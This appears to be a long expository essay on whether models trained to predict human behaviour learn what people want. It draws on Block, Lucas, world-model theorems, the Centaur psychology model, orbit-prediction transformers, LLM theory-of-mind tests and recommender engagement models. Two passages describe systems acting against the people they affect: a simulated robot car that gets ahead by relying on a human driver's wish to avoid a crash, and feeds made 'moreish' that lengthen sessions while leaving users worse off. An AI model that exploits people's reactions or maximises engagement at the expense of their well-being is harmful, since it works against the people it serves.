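The intentional stance works less well when people are irrational. Dennett holds that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. If this is true of the man who buys small bags of crisps but finishes any open bag, even a perfect predictor of his eating could not discover what he truly wants, because there would be no single answer.

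### A table of answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds convincing conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every possible hour-long typed conversation in which the replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. Each time somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any intelligence in its replies is that of its programmers.

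If the programmers worked out exactly what Aunt Bertha would say, their table would also predict her perfectly. It would contain her answers to questions about her plans and her nephew, but no part of it would represent anything she wants. The machine could make these predictions without understanding her, although the programmers would have needed to understand her to write the table.

Nobody could build such a table. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ different twenty-word sentences make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them. The number of possible conversations is then

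(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. He also suggests ways to shrink it, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, or imitating somebody who is bored and barely listening. These tricks put off the explosion in size but don't prevent it. He adds a second machine that would not grow in this way, which imitates a person by computing the paths of all the particles in their body, much as Dennett's Martians do. He does not think that this machine is intelligent either.

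A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the table's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. For prediction, the size of the table matters more than this dispute. A system of realistic size has to predict conversations it has never seen, so it needs regularities that hold across many conversations. A want is one such regularity. If Aunt Bertha wants to go home, dozens of her answers will be affected. But she may also have favourite phrases and stock replies, which are just as useful to a predictor. Because the table is impossible, a good predictor has to generalise, but this doesn't show that it has to do so by modelling wants.

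### When the rules change

A forecaster who relies on people's habits may do well until somebody changes the conditions that produced them. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) about the large statistical models that governments used to plan policy. He thought that these models forecast the economy well over short periods, but that this had no bearing on whether they could predict the effects of a new policy.

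One of his examples is how much people spend out of their income. In the theory he used, people base their spending on the income they expect in the long run. Suppose they spend 90% of that and save any temporary windfall. Suppose also that in the past one third of the variance in people's monthly income came from lasting changes, such as promotions, and two thirds from temporary ones, such as overtime. A forecaster who fits a line to the records will find that for every extra €100 of income, people spend on average an extra

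€100 × 0.9 × ⅓ = €30

This rule will keep working as long as the mixture of lasting and temporary changes stays the same. If the government then announced a permanent tax cut worth €100 a month, the forecaster would predict €30 of extra spending, but people would spend €90. If it instead sent everybody a single payment of €100, the forecaster would still predict €30, but people would spend almost none of the money.

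An economist who had modelled both people's taste for steady spending and their expectations would have been right each time. The taste, represented by the 90%, never changed. Economists have since tried to base their policy models on things they expect a new policy not to change, such as tastes, available technology and resource limits.

Lucas also explained how forecasters could succeed without such a model. They seldom used data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and adjusted them whenever recent forecasts had come out too high or too low. These constant corrections keep short-term forecasts accurate even if the equations are unreliable over the long run. A recommender retrained every night on the day's clicks could do well for the same reason.

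His argument gives predictors a reason to look for what stays the same when the rules change. This is often a desire, but a habit, such as finishing every open bag of crisps, can be just as stable.

### A robot that has to change lanes

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared predictors that model what a person wants with predictors that don't. They simulated a robot car on a three-lane road, with trucks ahead blocking the middle and right lanes and a human driver coming up from behind. The robot does best if it moves into the left lane in front of the driver, who will then slow down to make room. It loses time if it waits for the driver to pass.

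The driver was also a simulation. At every step he chose the actions that best satisfied a fixed set of wants, which were to make progress, stay on the road and in the middle of a lane, drive smoothly and avoid other cars. The researchers gave the robot one of three methods:

- A goal-based model, which assumed that the driver had these kinds of wants and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much each one mattered to him.
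- A black-box model, a neural network that learned to predict the driver's movements directly.
- A method with no model of the driver at all, which learned by trial and error what the robot should do.

Both kinds of model started with data on the driver alone on the road. Their predictions were similar at first, but only the robot with the goal-based model moved in front of him from the start. Its model already included the driver's wish to avoid collisions, which implied that he would brake.

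The black-box model did not improve with data from a robot that drove past at a constant speed, because the driver had hardly reacted to it. Letting the robot collect its own data did not help either, because it began by waiting for the driver to pass. Its data therefore never showed him making room, and it kept waiting. The black-box model matched the goal-based model only when Swamy and colleagues gave it examples from a robot that already merged in the best way, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. The trial-and-error method needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse.

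This comparison favoured the goal-based model, since the simulated driver worked exactly as the model assumed. Swamy and colleagues repeated it with eight altered drivers, including one that had blind spots, one that planned only a single step ahead, one that panicked when another car came close, and one that aggressively tried to stay in front. The goal-based model still did better at first. Given enough data, the black-box model usually caught up, but it never did better than the goal-based model.

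Some of this success was luck. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot, so the robot pulled out in front of him. Pulling out was the better choice in the long run, but the robot planned only a few steps ahead, so it would not have done this with a correct prediction. Swamy and colleagues expect that in most tasks a black-box model with enough of the right data would eventually do better than a goal-based model with wrong assumptions.

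The experiment supports a modest version of the argument. A model of what people want lets a system predict reactions it has never observed, and with much less data. But such a system won't necessarily treat people well. The robot was rewarded for its own progress and safety, and it got ahead by relying on the driver's wish to avoid a crash.

### Theorems about agents that adapt

Computer scientists have recently proved that some kinds of success are impossible without a model of one's surroundings. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) point out that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 is much weaker than what it supposedly showed, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. They note that a trivial controller can satisfy the original theorem. Their own theorem concerns causal models, which state which variables affect which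 others and how strongly, so that one can work out what would happen if a variable were changed.

In their set-up, an agent observes some facts and makes a decision. It then receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and on the state of the world. Somebody intervenes in the world, for example by fixing a variable at a certain value, and tells the agent about the change. The agent has to decide well straight away, without any retraining. Its regret, δ, is again what it can expect to lose by comparison with the best policy. Richens and Everitt assume that:

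- The agent's regret is small for every such intervention on every variable, including variables it can't observe, and for every random mixture of interventions.
- The agent's decision doesn't change any of the other variables that affect its utility.
- The best decision is not the same in every possible version of the environment.

For almost all environments that meet these conditions, anyone who knew an agent's decisions under all the interventions could work out a causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model is exact if the agent's regret is zero. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing.

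A simplified example shows how decisions can contain this information. Suppose a system guesses each morning whether a commuter will drive or take the bus, and scores a point when it is right. When her car works, she takes the bus with probability *p*. One day, the system learns that there is a probability *q* that somebody has disabled her car, which would force her to take the bus. The total probability that she takes the bus is now *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*, so the system should guess "bus" when this is more than ½. If its guess switches from "car" to "bus" as *q* rises past ⅜, then *p* must be ⅕. One can therefore calculate from the guesses how often she takes the bus when her car works, even though the system never states it. The proof uses the same method, looking for the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's best decision changes.

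The words "almost all" exclude environments in which a variable doesn't affect the best decision because its effects happen to cancel out. In Richens and Everitt's example, a variable changes the spread of outcomes but not their average. They show that such coincidences are vanishingly rare.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that carry out a series of actions. The agent can see the complete state of its environment, which has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. Which option it chooses is evidence of which it has the better chance of completing, and from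 enough such choices one can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. If the agent's chance of reaching any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent. If it can pursue 51 sub-goals in a row, the error is at most 0.14. With 5,001 sub-goals, it is at most 0.014. So an agent can fail often and still need an accurate model if it pursues long enough goals, though it may know little about rare events.

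Richens and colleagues proved, however, that we can't infer any limits on the probabilities from the choices of an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, even if the agent is optimal. A recommender that always picks whatever is most likely to get the next click resembles this kind of agent, but if it works by estimating the probability of each click, it contains those estimates anyway.

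### Agents that must work out where they are

Both theorems assume that the agent has a lot of information. Richens and Everitt's agent knows which change has taken place, and the agent in the later theorem can see the whole state of its environment. A chatbot, however, has to infer from the conversation what its user wants.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to find out for themselves which environment they are in. Suppose two environments bring the agent to situations that look the same but require different actions. The paper proves that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both environments must have something in its memory that distinguishes them. The proof assumes that any good agent is reasonably likely to reach that situation, that no action is right in both environments, and that a wrong action worsens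 the agent's performance by a definite amount.

The experiment used a small simulated maze, where a corridor led to a fork and the agent's goal was at the end of one arm. In half the cases, the controls for up and down were swapped, which the agent could discover only by trying them. Agents without memory reached the right end 19% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because their training pulled them in opposite directions and they often dithered at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of cases. When they first arrived at the fork, a probe could not predict from their internal states whether the controls were swapped. After they had tried one arm and come back, the probe was correct at least 97% of the time.

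An agent doesn't need to remember differences that never affect what it should do. Yamin and colleagues call two environments "control-equivalent" if the same actions are close to optimal in both, for every goal and in every state. For a pantry that only has to keep people supplied, the contented crisp-eater and the one who wishes he could stop are equivalent in this sense, so it can treat them alike without failing at its task. If its task were to help them eat as they would like to, it would have to tell them apart.

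### How a model can include desires but not interests

All these theorems imply that an agent must have information about whatever affects its success. If a system's only task is to predict behaviour, its success depends on the causes of behaviour. A man's craving for crisps and his wish to eat fewer are both causes, because they affect what he buys. A predictor that has to cope with changes in either must account for both. If neither ever changes, the theorems don't apply, and a record of his habits may be enough.

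How the crisps affect his life is another matter, because that comes after the behaviour:

wants and habits → eating the crisps → how well his life goes

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only variables that affect the agent's utility. A system that scores a point for predicting whether the man eats the crisps gets that point whether or not they do him any good. Effects on his well-being are relevant to prediction if they influence what he does later. If he feels ill and buys smaller bags the next week, a system that predicts his shopping will need to allow for that, but it can ignore the illness if he changes nothing.

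Some interests affect behaviour only in circumstances that may never arise. A woman who has never touched a cello might have loved playing one. A system can leave this out when predicting her life as it is, but it would matter for predicting what she would do if somebody gave her a cello. Even that prediction would only require working out whether she would keep playing, not whether playing made her life better.

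Predicting behaviour also doesn't require deciding between conflicting wants. A good model might accurately estimate the strength of both the man's craving and his wish to eat less. Someone who wanted to help him would also have to know which one to support. Forecasts of his behaviour don't depend on the answer, and as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, his behaviour alone doesn't determine it.

The theorems also don't specify what form the information takes. They hold for any agent that performs well enough, however it works inside. If Block's table were extended to list the best decision under every possible intervention, it would meet their conditions, but nothing inside it would correspond to a causal model until someone calculated one from its entries. The theorems don't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent either. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal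 model if its training data are compatible with several, which is common when the data come only from observation. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network has an internal model of what people want and uses it.

A better reason to expect a predictor to learn about people's interests is that people write about them. A language model has to predict diaries, medical advice and letters of regret, and to do this well it would need an accurate model of what people believe is good for them. Where most people are wrong about what is good for them, the model would predict their writing less well if it corrected the mistake.

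## What have models trained on human behaviour been found to represent?

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta had already trained on a vast amount of text, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur is a natural place to test whether a model that predicts people well comes to represent what they want.

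### How well Centaur predicts people

Binz and colleagues rewrote every experiment as plain text. A typical transcript describes two slot machines, gives the instruction to win as many points as possible, and then records each choice and its result. They trained the model with the usual cross-entropy loss, but computed it only on participants' choices, so predicting the instructions did not lower the loss.

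Centaur's developers held out a tenth of the participants for testing, and compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. The average loss was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the specialised models. A model would get a loss of 0.44 if it always gave a probability of e^−0.44, or about 64%, to the choice the person made. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

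It also did well on experiments outside its training data. One was a familiar task with a new story, in which participants travelled by magic carpet instead of by spaceship. Another had three slot machines, whereas the training data only included games with two or with more than three. The hardest used logic questions based on the entrance test for American law schools, and Binz and colleagues had deliberately left all logic experiments out of the training data. The table gives each average loss as a probability, converted in the same way as above.

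| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | none available |

Binz and colleagues offer further evidence that Centaur captures something about how people think. When they let it play a slot machine game by itself, it scored about as many points as people do and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In another experiment, participants guessed the moves of other players in simple economic games. Centaur guessed right 64% of the time when the other players were human, but only 35% of the time when they were computer programs, and human participants had shown a similar difference. People also tend to respond more slowly when they are less sure. Statistical models based on Centaur's uncertainty explained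 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's.

Researchers used Centaur's activations to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the magic carpet task or an abstract version of it. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. For scans of people reading unrelated sentences, the improvement over Llama was very small.

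### What Centaur's accuracy depends on

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relied on statistical patterns in the transcripts and paid little attention to what the task was. They took the four experiments on which it did best and changed its input in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did.
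- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained.
- They deleted everything except the participant's earlier choices, leaving a list of letters.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four experiments when it was given no instructions or was told to output J. When it was given only a list of letters, it did so in two of the four. It always did best with the original text, so the missing information did affect its predictions.

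Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions. Its response to the order to output J is weak evidence for this, because the transcript still showed the participant pressing other keys, and anyone predicting his behaviour would have expected him to keep ignoring the order. Its results with the lists of letters are stronger evidence. The lists contain little besides habits, such as how often someone repeats their last choice, yet in two experiments they were enough for Centaur to beat models designed for the task. According to Liu and Ding, Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* had already found that Centaur kept most of its lead when the instructions lacked crucial information.

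Schroeder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, slightly reworded questions in ways that greatly changed their meaning, and found that language models, including Centaur, then gave notably different answers from people. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory*, object that Centaur has none of the basic limits of the human mind, and so behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions.

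Habits can also make a predictor look better than it is. Suppose someone plays two slot machines a hundred times and switches once, halfway through, because the better machine has become the worse one. Predicting that they always repeat their last choice would be right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a player who followed that rule would never switch to the better machine.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested whether Centaur has this weakness by comparing it with a simple simulated learner in a game with such a switch. Centaur predicted the learner's choices better than Llama did. But when Centaur played by itself, it adapted only weakly after the switch, and in some runs not at all. Llama played more like the learner.

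Namazova and colleagues also used human data from a game in which people have either one free choice or six. People with six choices try the less promising machine more often, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted these choices about as well as a specialised model, but did not show the same pattern when playing alone. This conflicts with what Binz and colleagues found for the same game. However, they compared total points and an overall measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed with the number of turns left, so Centaur may explore about as much as people do but at different times. A specialised model was also better than Centaur at both predicting people's choices and playing in a card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data and in which the sorting rule changes without warning.

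### Behaviour without cognition

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that even perfect predictions would not make Centaur a theory of the mind. They think such a theory has to describe mechanisms, which rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur's method would fit such data just as readily as real data. They therefore call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They also point out that Llama has about 7,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, for every choice in Psych-101. This overstates the problem somewhat, since Binz and colleagues left those parameters unchanged and trained only about ten added ones per choice.

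Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, describe an "ascription fallacy", in which people conclude that a machine works as humans do because it matches human performance. They gave other language models a description of the spaceship task, without training them on people's choices in it. These models predicted the choices about as well as Centaur in some cases, and their activations also matched brain scans closely. A close match to the scans is therefore poor evidence that training on people's choices gave Centaur a human way of thinking.

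Binz and colleagues write that the next step is to turn Centaur into a finished theory, and they give an example of how this might work. In one experiment, people chose between two products rated by four experts of varying reliability. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

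They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new formula that took a weighted average of both considerations scored 71.7. This short, readable formula predicted people's choices as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters. Centaur's predictions had identified which choices were predictable but did not explain them.

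None of this shows that Centaur represents what people want. Binz and colleagues leave a closer look at its internal representations to future work. Psych-101 is also a poor source of evidence about wants, because the instructions often tell participants what to aim for. If everyone is trying to win points, a model can ignore differences in what people want. Some experiments depend on personal preferences, such as those that offer a choice between money now and more money later. But even there, someone's earlier choices may be enough to predict the next one.

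### Orbits without forces

It is hard to check whether a model has found the causes of human behaviour when people disagree about what those causes are. Physicists know what keeps planets in their orbits. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse, which allowed him to predict its position very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

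F = G *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict where planets would be next in solar systems outside its training data, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. They then asked whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation.

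An inductive bias probe tests how a model guesses the remaining cases of a new task after seeing only a few examples. These guesses depend on what the model learned before, and the model's tendencies in guessing are its inductive bias. Unlike the probes described earlier, this test does not look at activations.

One of their simpler experiments shows how the test works. A counter starts on the first of five squares in a row, and a model learns to continue sequences of moves: left, right or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end on the second square. The researchers now label every square 0 or 1 at random, and train the model to give the right label for a small number of sequences. They do this again and again with new random labels. A model that keeps track of the counter's position should always give those two sequences the same label, whatever the label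 happens to be. It should also often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares. Two scores measure this:

R-IB = probability of the same answer when the true state is the same

D-IB = 1 − probability of the same answer when the true states differ

Vafa and colleagues report both measures on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. After learning the moves, a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both networks had learned to continue the sequences without making an illegal move.

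The true state of the planets consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on this state. The transformer often gave similar answers for planets in very different states, and different answers for planets in similar states.

They also trained it to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of one of the masses, and not on distance. When they applied the same search to a model that had received the true state, it found Newton's law every time.

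Their results for the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. Networks trained on records of games almost always chose legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained some of these networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructed boards often had pieces in the wrong places but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The networks had kept enough information to work out which moves could come next, but had lost some of the other information about the board. Similarly, a model trained only to predict snacking could fail to represent which people wish they could stop.

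### How Liu and colleagues recovered the forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the missing forces to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the planets' positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word, instead of giving the model coordinates as ordinary numbers. At the start of training, two neighbouring intervals were therefore no more alike for the model than two distant ones. It had to learn from the data which intervals were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not work out distances or forces.

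Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as plain numbers, but this let small errors build up as the model predicted one position after another, until its planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding a little random noise to the positions during training made the model much better at recovering from its own mistakes.

They still did not find the forces clearly represented until they also limited how much of the past the model could use. They compared a model that received up to 100 past positions with one that received only two. A linear probe could read the force from the two-position model's activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for the 100-position model. But a probe could read the size and shape of the ellipse from the 100-position model with an R² of about 0.998, so that model had learned Kepler's description, while the two-position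 model had learned something closer to Newton's.

A standard approximation from physics helps to explain this. If **r**(*t*) is the planet's position at time *t*, and Δ*t* is a short interval, then

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)(Δ*t*)²

where **a** is the acceleration, which equals the force divided by the planet's mass. The model already has the two positions, so the acceleration is the only thing left to work out. A model with 100 positions can simply continue the curve. It also predicts better, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise.

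These experiments used a simpler setting than those of Vafa and colleagues, with one planet and a fixed sun. The linear probes also do not show whether the model used the forces. Still, the experiments show that Vafa and colleagues' result does not reflect a general limit of transformers.

### From planets to people

The orbits show that accurate predictions do not reveal what a model has learned. A model can predict where a planet will be from either its ellipse or the forces on it, just as a model may be able to predict what a user will click on from either habits or wants. The difference appears when circumstances change, as in Lucas's tax cut example. If another star passed close to the sun, the planets would leave their ellipses, but Newton's law would still describe how they moved.

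Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that giving a model more data about each person will not necessarily help it learn the causes of their behaviour. Given a long history, the orbit model could predict well by continuing a pattern. A recommender with years of viewing records might do the same.

Their solution of shortening the model's memory would not work for people. A planet's last two positions are enough to predict the next one, but a person's last two clicks are weak evidence of what they want, so a recommender with a shorter memory would just have less evidence. Also, only gravity moves the simulated planets, whereas a person's behaviour depends on habits, moods and what is within reach as well as on what they want.

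Liu and colleagues also knew the correct force at every moment, so they could check whether a probe had found it. Nobody has a comparable record of what people truly want, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot provide one. Researchers can instead simulate people whose wants they have chosen, as Shah and colleagues did, or rely on what real people say they want.

Language models may have an easier task than the orbit models did, because their training data includes what people write about their wants, while the orbit models' data included no explanations of physics.

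### Predicting actions and inferring desires

Someone who understands why people act can predict what a person will do from what the person wants, and infer what the person wants from what they do. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others a theory of mind. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the predictions and inferences made by OpenAI's GPT-4o were consistent with each other. They ran the test in November 2024, and the model is now several generations old.

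In their stories, a character stands next to a closed box, about fifty steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character has beliefs about what is inside and likes at least one of the two fruits. For each of the 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container the character would open. Its predictions came closest to those of a simple model of human reasoning that combines desires, beliefs and effort.

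Another version of the problem was set at a film festival, with action films and romances in place of the two fruits, and screenings in 5 and 90 minutes in place of the containers. A model with a general understanding of desires should treat the two stories alike. The correlation between GPT-4o's answers in the two stories was 0.48 for what the character would do, 0.78 for what the character believed, and only 0.18 for what the character wanted. Some of the mismatch may be reasonable, since a person might mind waiting an extra 85 minutes more than a short walk.

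A stricter test used only one story at a time. For a character with given beliefs, Bayes' rule connects the two kinds of answer:

P(desire | action) ∝ P(action | desire) × P(desire)

Suppose John thinks the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples. A model predicts that he will cross the room with probability 0.9 if he dislikes oranges and 0.1 if he likes both fruits. Suppose these are the only two possibilities and are equally likely. If John crosses the room, the model should put the probability that he dislikes oranges at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. The test checks only whether the model's answers agree with each other, so a model can pass even if its original predictions were wrong.

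GPT-4o's direct answers did not agree well with those implied by its own predictions in either story. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and shorter paper, reports that for desires the correlation between the two was 0.57 in the film story but was not positive in the fruit story. It also reports a more generous test, which checked only whether the desire GPT-4o inferred would lead it to predict the action it had just explained. In the film story it did so 83.5% of the time, but there were only two possible actions, so many different desires lead to the same one.

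The results suggest that GPT-4o did not use one consistent model of people for both tasks, but it is less clear whether it represented desires at all. In the fruit story, the simple model of human reasoning predicts that the character will open the nearby box in 85% of cases, so an observer learns little about his tastes from seeing him do so. The earlier paper also reports that GPT-4o handles "dislikes" as two pieces, "dis" and "likes", which made the estimated probability of that answer too high, although its authors doubt that this affected their conclusions. All these tests used only GPT-4o's answers, not its activations.

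### Information that models do not apply

A model may also give the right answer about someone's mind when asked, and then make a prediction that ignores it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models, and had human annotators check them. In one, a tin of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The researchers asked whether Mary was likely to know about the mould, whether she would pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. An updated version of the paper includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Some of the results were:

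| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50% cannot come from guessing. The models often judged Mary as if she knew about the mould. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, even after the researchers told it to think step by step. It reasoned from the snake's presence to what a sensible person would do about a snake, without considering that the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

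Gu and colleagues then added the model's own answer about awareness to the next question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% for predicting what people would do, and from 25% to 84% for judging whether it was reasonable. GPT-4o also improved, but still got only 42% of the judgements right. For Claude at least, much of the problem was failing to apply information it could already provide.

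*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) offers a likely explanation. It divides reasoning about other minds into two steps, recognising that somebody's point of view matters and then working out what it is. A model asked what Mary will do has to recognise for itself that her point of view matters, whereas a direct question about what she knows already makes that clear.

The stories test whether models keep track of what people know, on the assumption that nobody wants mouldy crisps. Models could easily have the same problem with desires. A chatbot might correctly say that a user wants to eat less junk food, and still suggest a large bag of crisps when he asks what to buy for a film night.

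## How far do clicks and viewing time track what users want?

Recommender systems have to rely mostly on engagement, whereas language models can learn about people's wants from what people write. If engagement closely followed users' wants, a system that predicted it well would also rank posts roughly as users would like. Researchers have compared engagement with users' wants on Facebook and Twitter, and found that they often agree but differ for certain kinds of posts and reactions.

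### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "inversion problem" for cases where a task's goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's judgement, but the data record only behaviour. Solving the task then requires inferring the mental state from the behaviour it produced.

They compare inferring what users want from clicks and viewing time to using sonar. A submarine commander can't see out, and knows only how long each sound takes to come back. To turn these times into distances, she needs to know how fast sound travels through the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. If an echo returns after two seconds and sound travels at 1,500 metres per second, the object is 1,500 metres away. If the speed is 1,450 metres per second, the object is 50 metres closer than she thinks. A thousand more echoes from the same object would help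 her predict the next one precisely, but she couldn't work out the speed from them.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that behavioural data are more misleading than sonar echo times because they seem to need no interpretation. For example, a hospital may want software that reads X-rays with an expert's judgement. Developers usually train such software on X-rays and radiologists' diagnoses of them, so it learns to predict what a radiologist would say. But radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, and after several healthy patients they may feel that a sick one is due. Training on more diagnoses of the same kind would make the software better at predicting what radiologists say, including their mistakes. To correct for tiredness, the developers would need to know how long each radiologist had been at work and how tiredness affects diagnoses. Kleinberg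 and colleagues know of no medical software that takes this into account.

Correcting for bias in clicks can be useful even when the correction is imperfect. People click on the first few search results partly because they come first, and often stop before reaching a better one. Researchers measured this effect by tracking eye movements, and engineers then adjusted search rankings to allow for it.

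### Two selves with one account

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg and colleagues present a mathematical model of a user with two selves. The user sees one item after another, such as a series of short videos. If an item appeals to his impulsive self, he goes straight on to the next. Otherwise his deliberate self decides whether to stay, as it does whether to open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones.

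After each item, there is a probability *q* that the deliberate self still wants more, so on average it wants 1/(1 − *q*) items. There is also a probability *p* that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. Once the deliberate self has had enough, the user watches another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average before he manages to leave. An item is worth *v* on average while the deliberate self is still interested and nothing afterwards, and each one takes up time that he could have spent on something worth W. The average session length T and the average value S of a visit are then

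T = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

S = (*v* − W)/(1 − *q*) − *p*W/(1 − *p*)

The unwanted items increase T but reduce S. The platform can observe T but not S. If W is 1 and *v* is 1.5, four feeds might compare like this:

| Feed | Moreishness *p* | Items wanted | Unwanted items | Session length T | Value S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
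| More moreish | 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

Two of the new feeds lengthen the average session from 10 items to 14, but one makes the user better off and the other makes him much worse off. A platform that looks only at average session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions get longer until a visit is worth nothing to the user. Beyond that point, his deliberate self stops opening the app, and engagement falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why people who spend a lot of time on a platform sometimes suddenly delete their accounts.

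They prove that when the most engaging feed is not the best one for the user, it must either tempt him more strongly to keep going than the best feed would, or hold his interest for longer while giving him less value per item. Someone may watch a long series of instructional videos without any weakness of will, even though one short video would have told him what he needed.

The most engaging feed is close to the best one if all its items are about equally valuable and none is very moreish, meaning hard to stop consuming. Adding some moreish content may also increase both engagement and value, up to a point, if that content is more enjoyable too. Whether engagement is a good guide to value therefore depends on the content.

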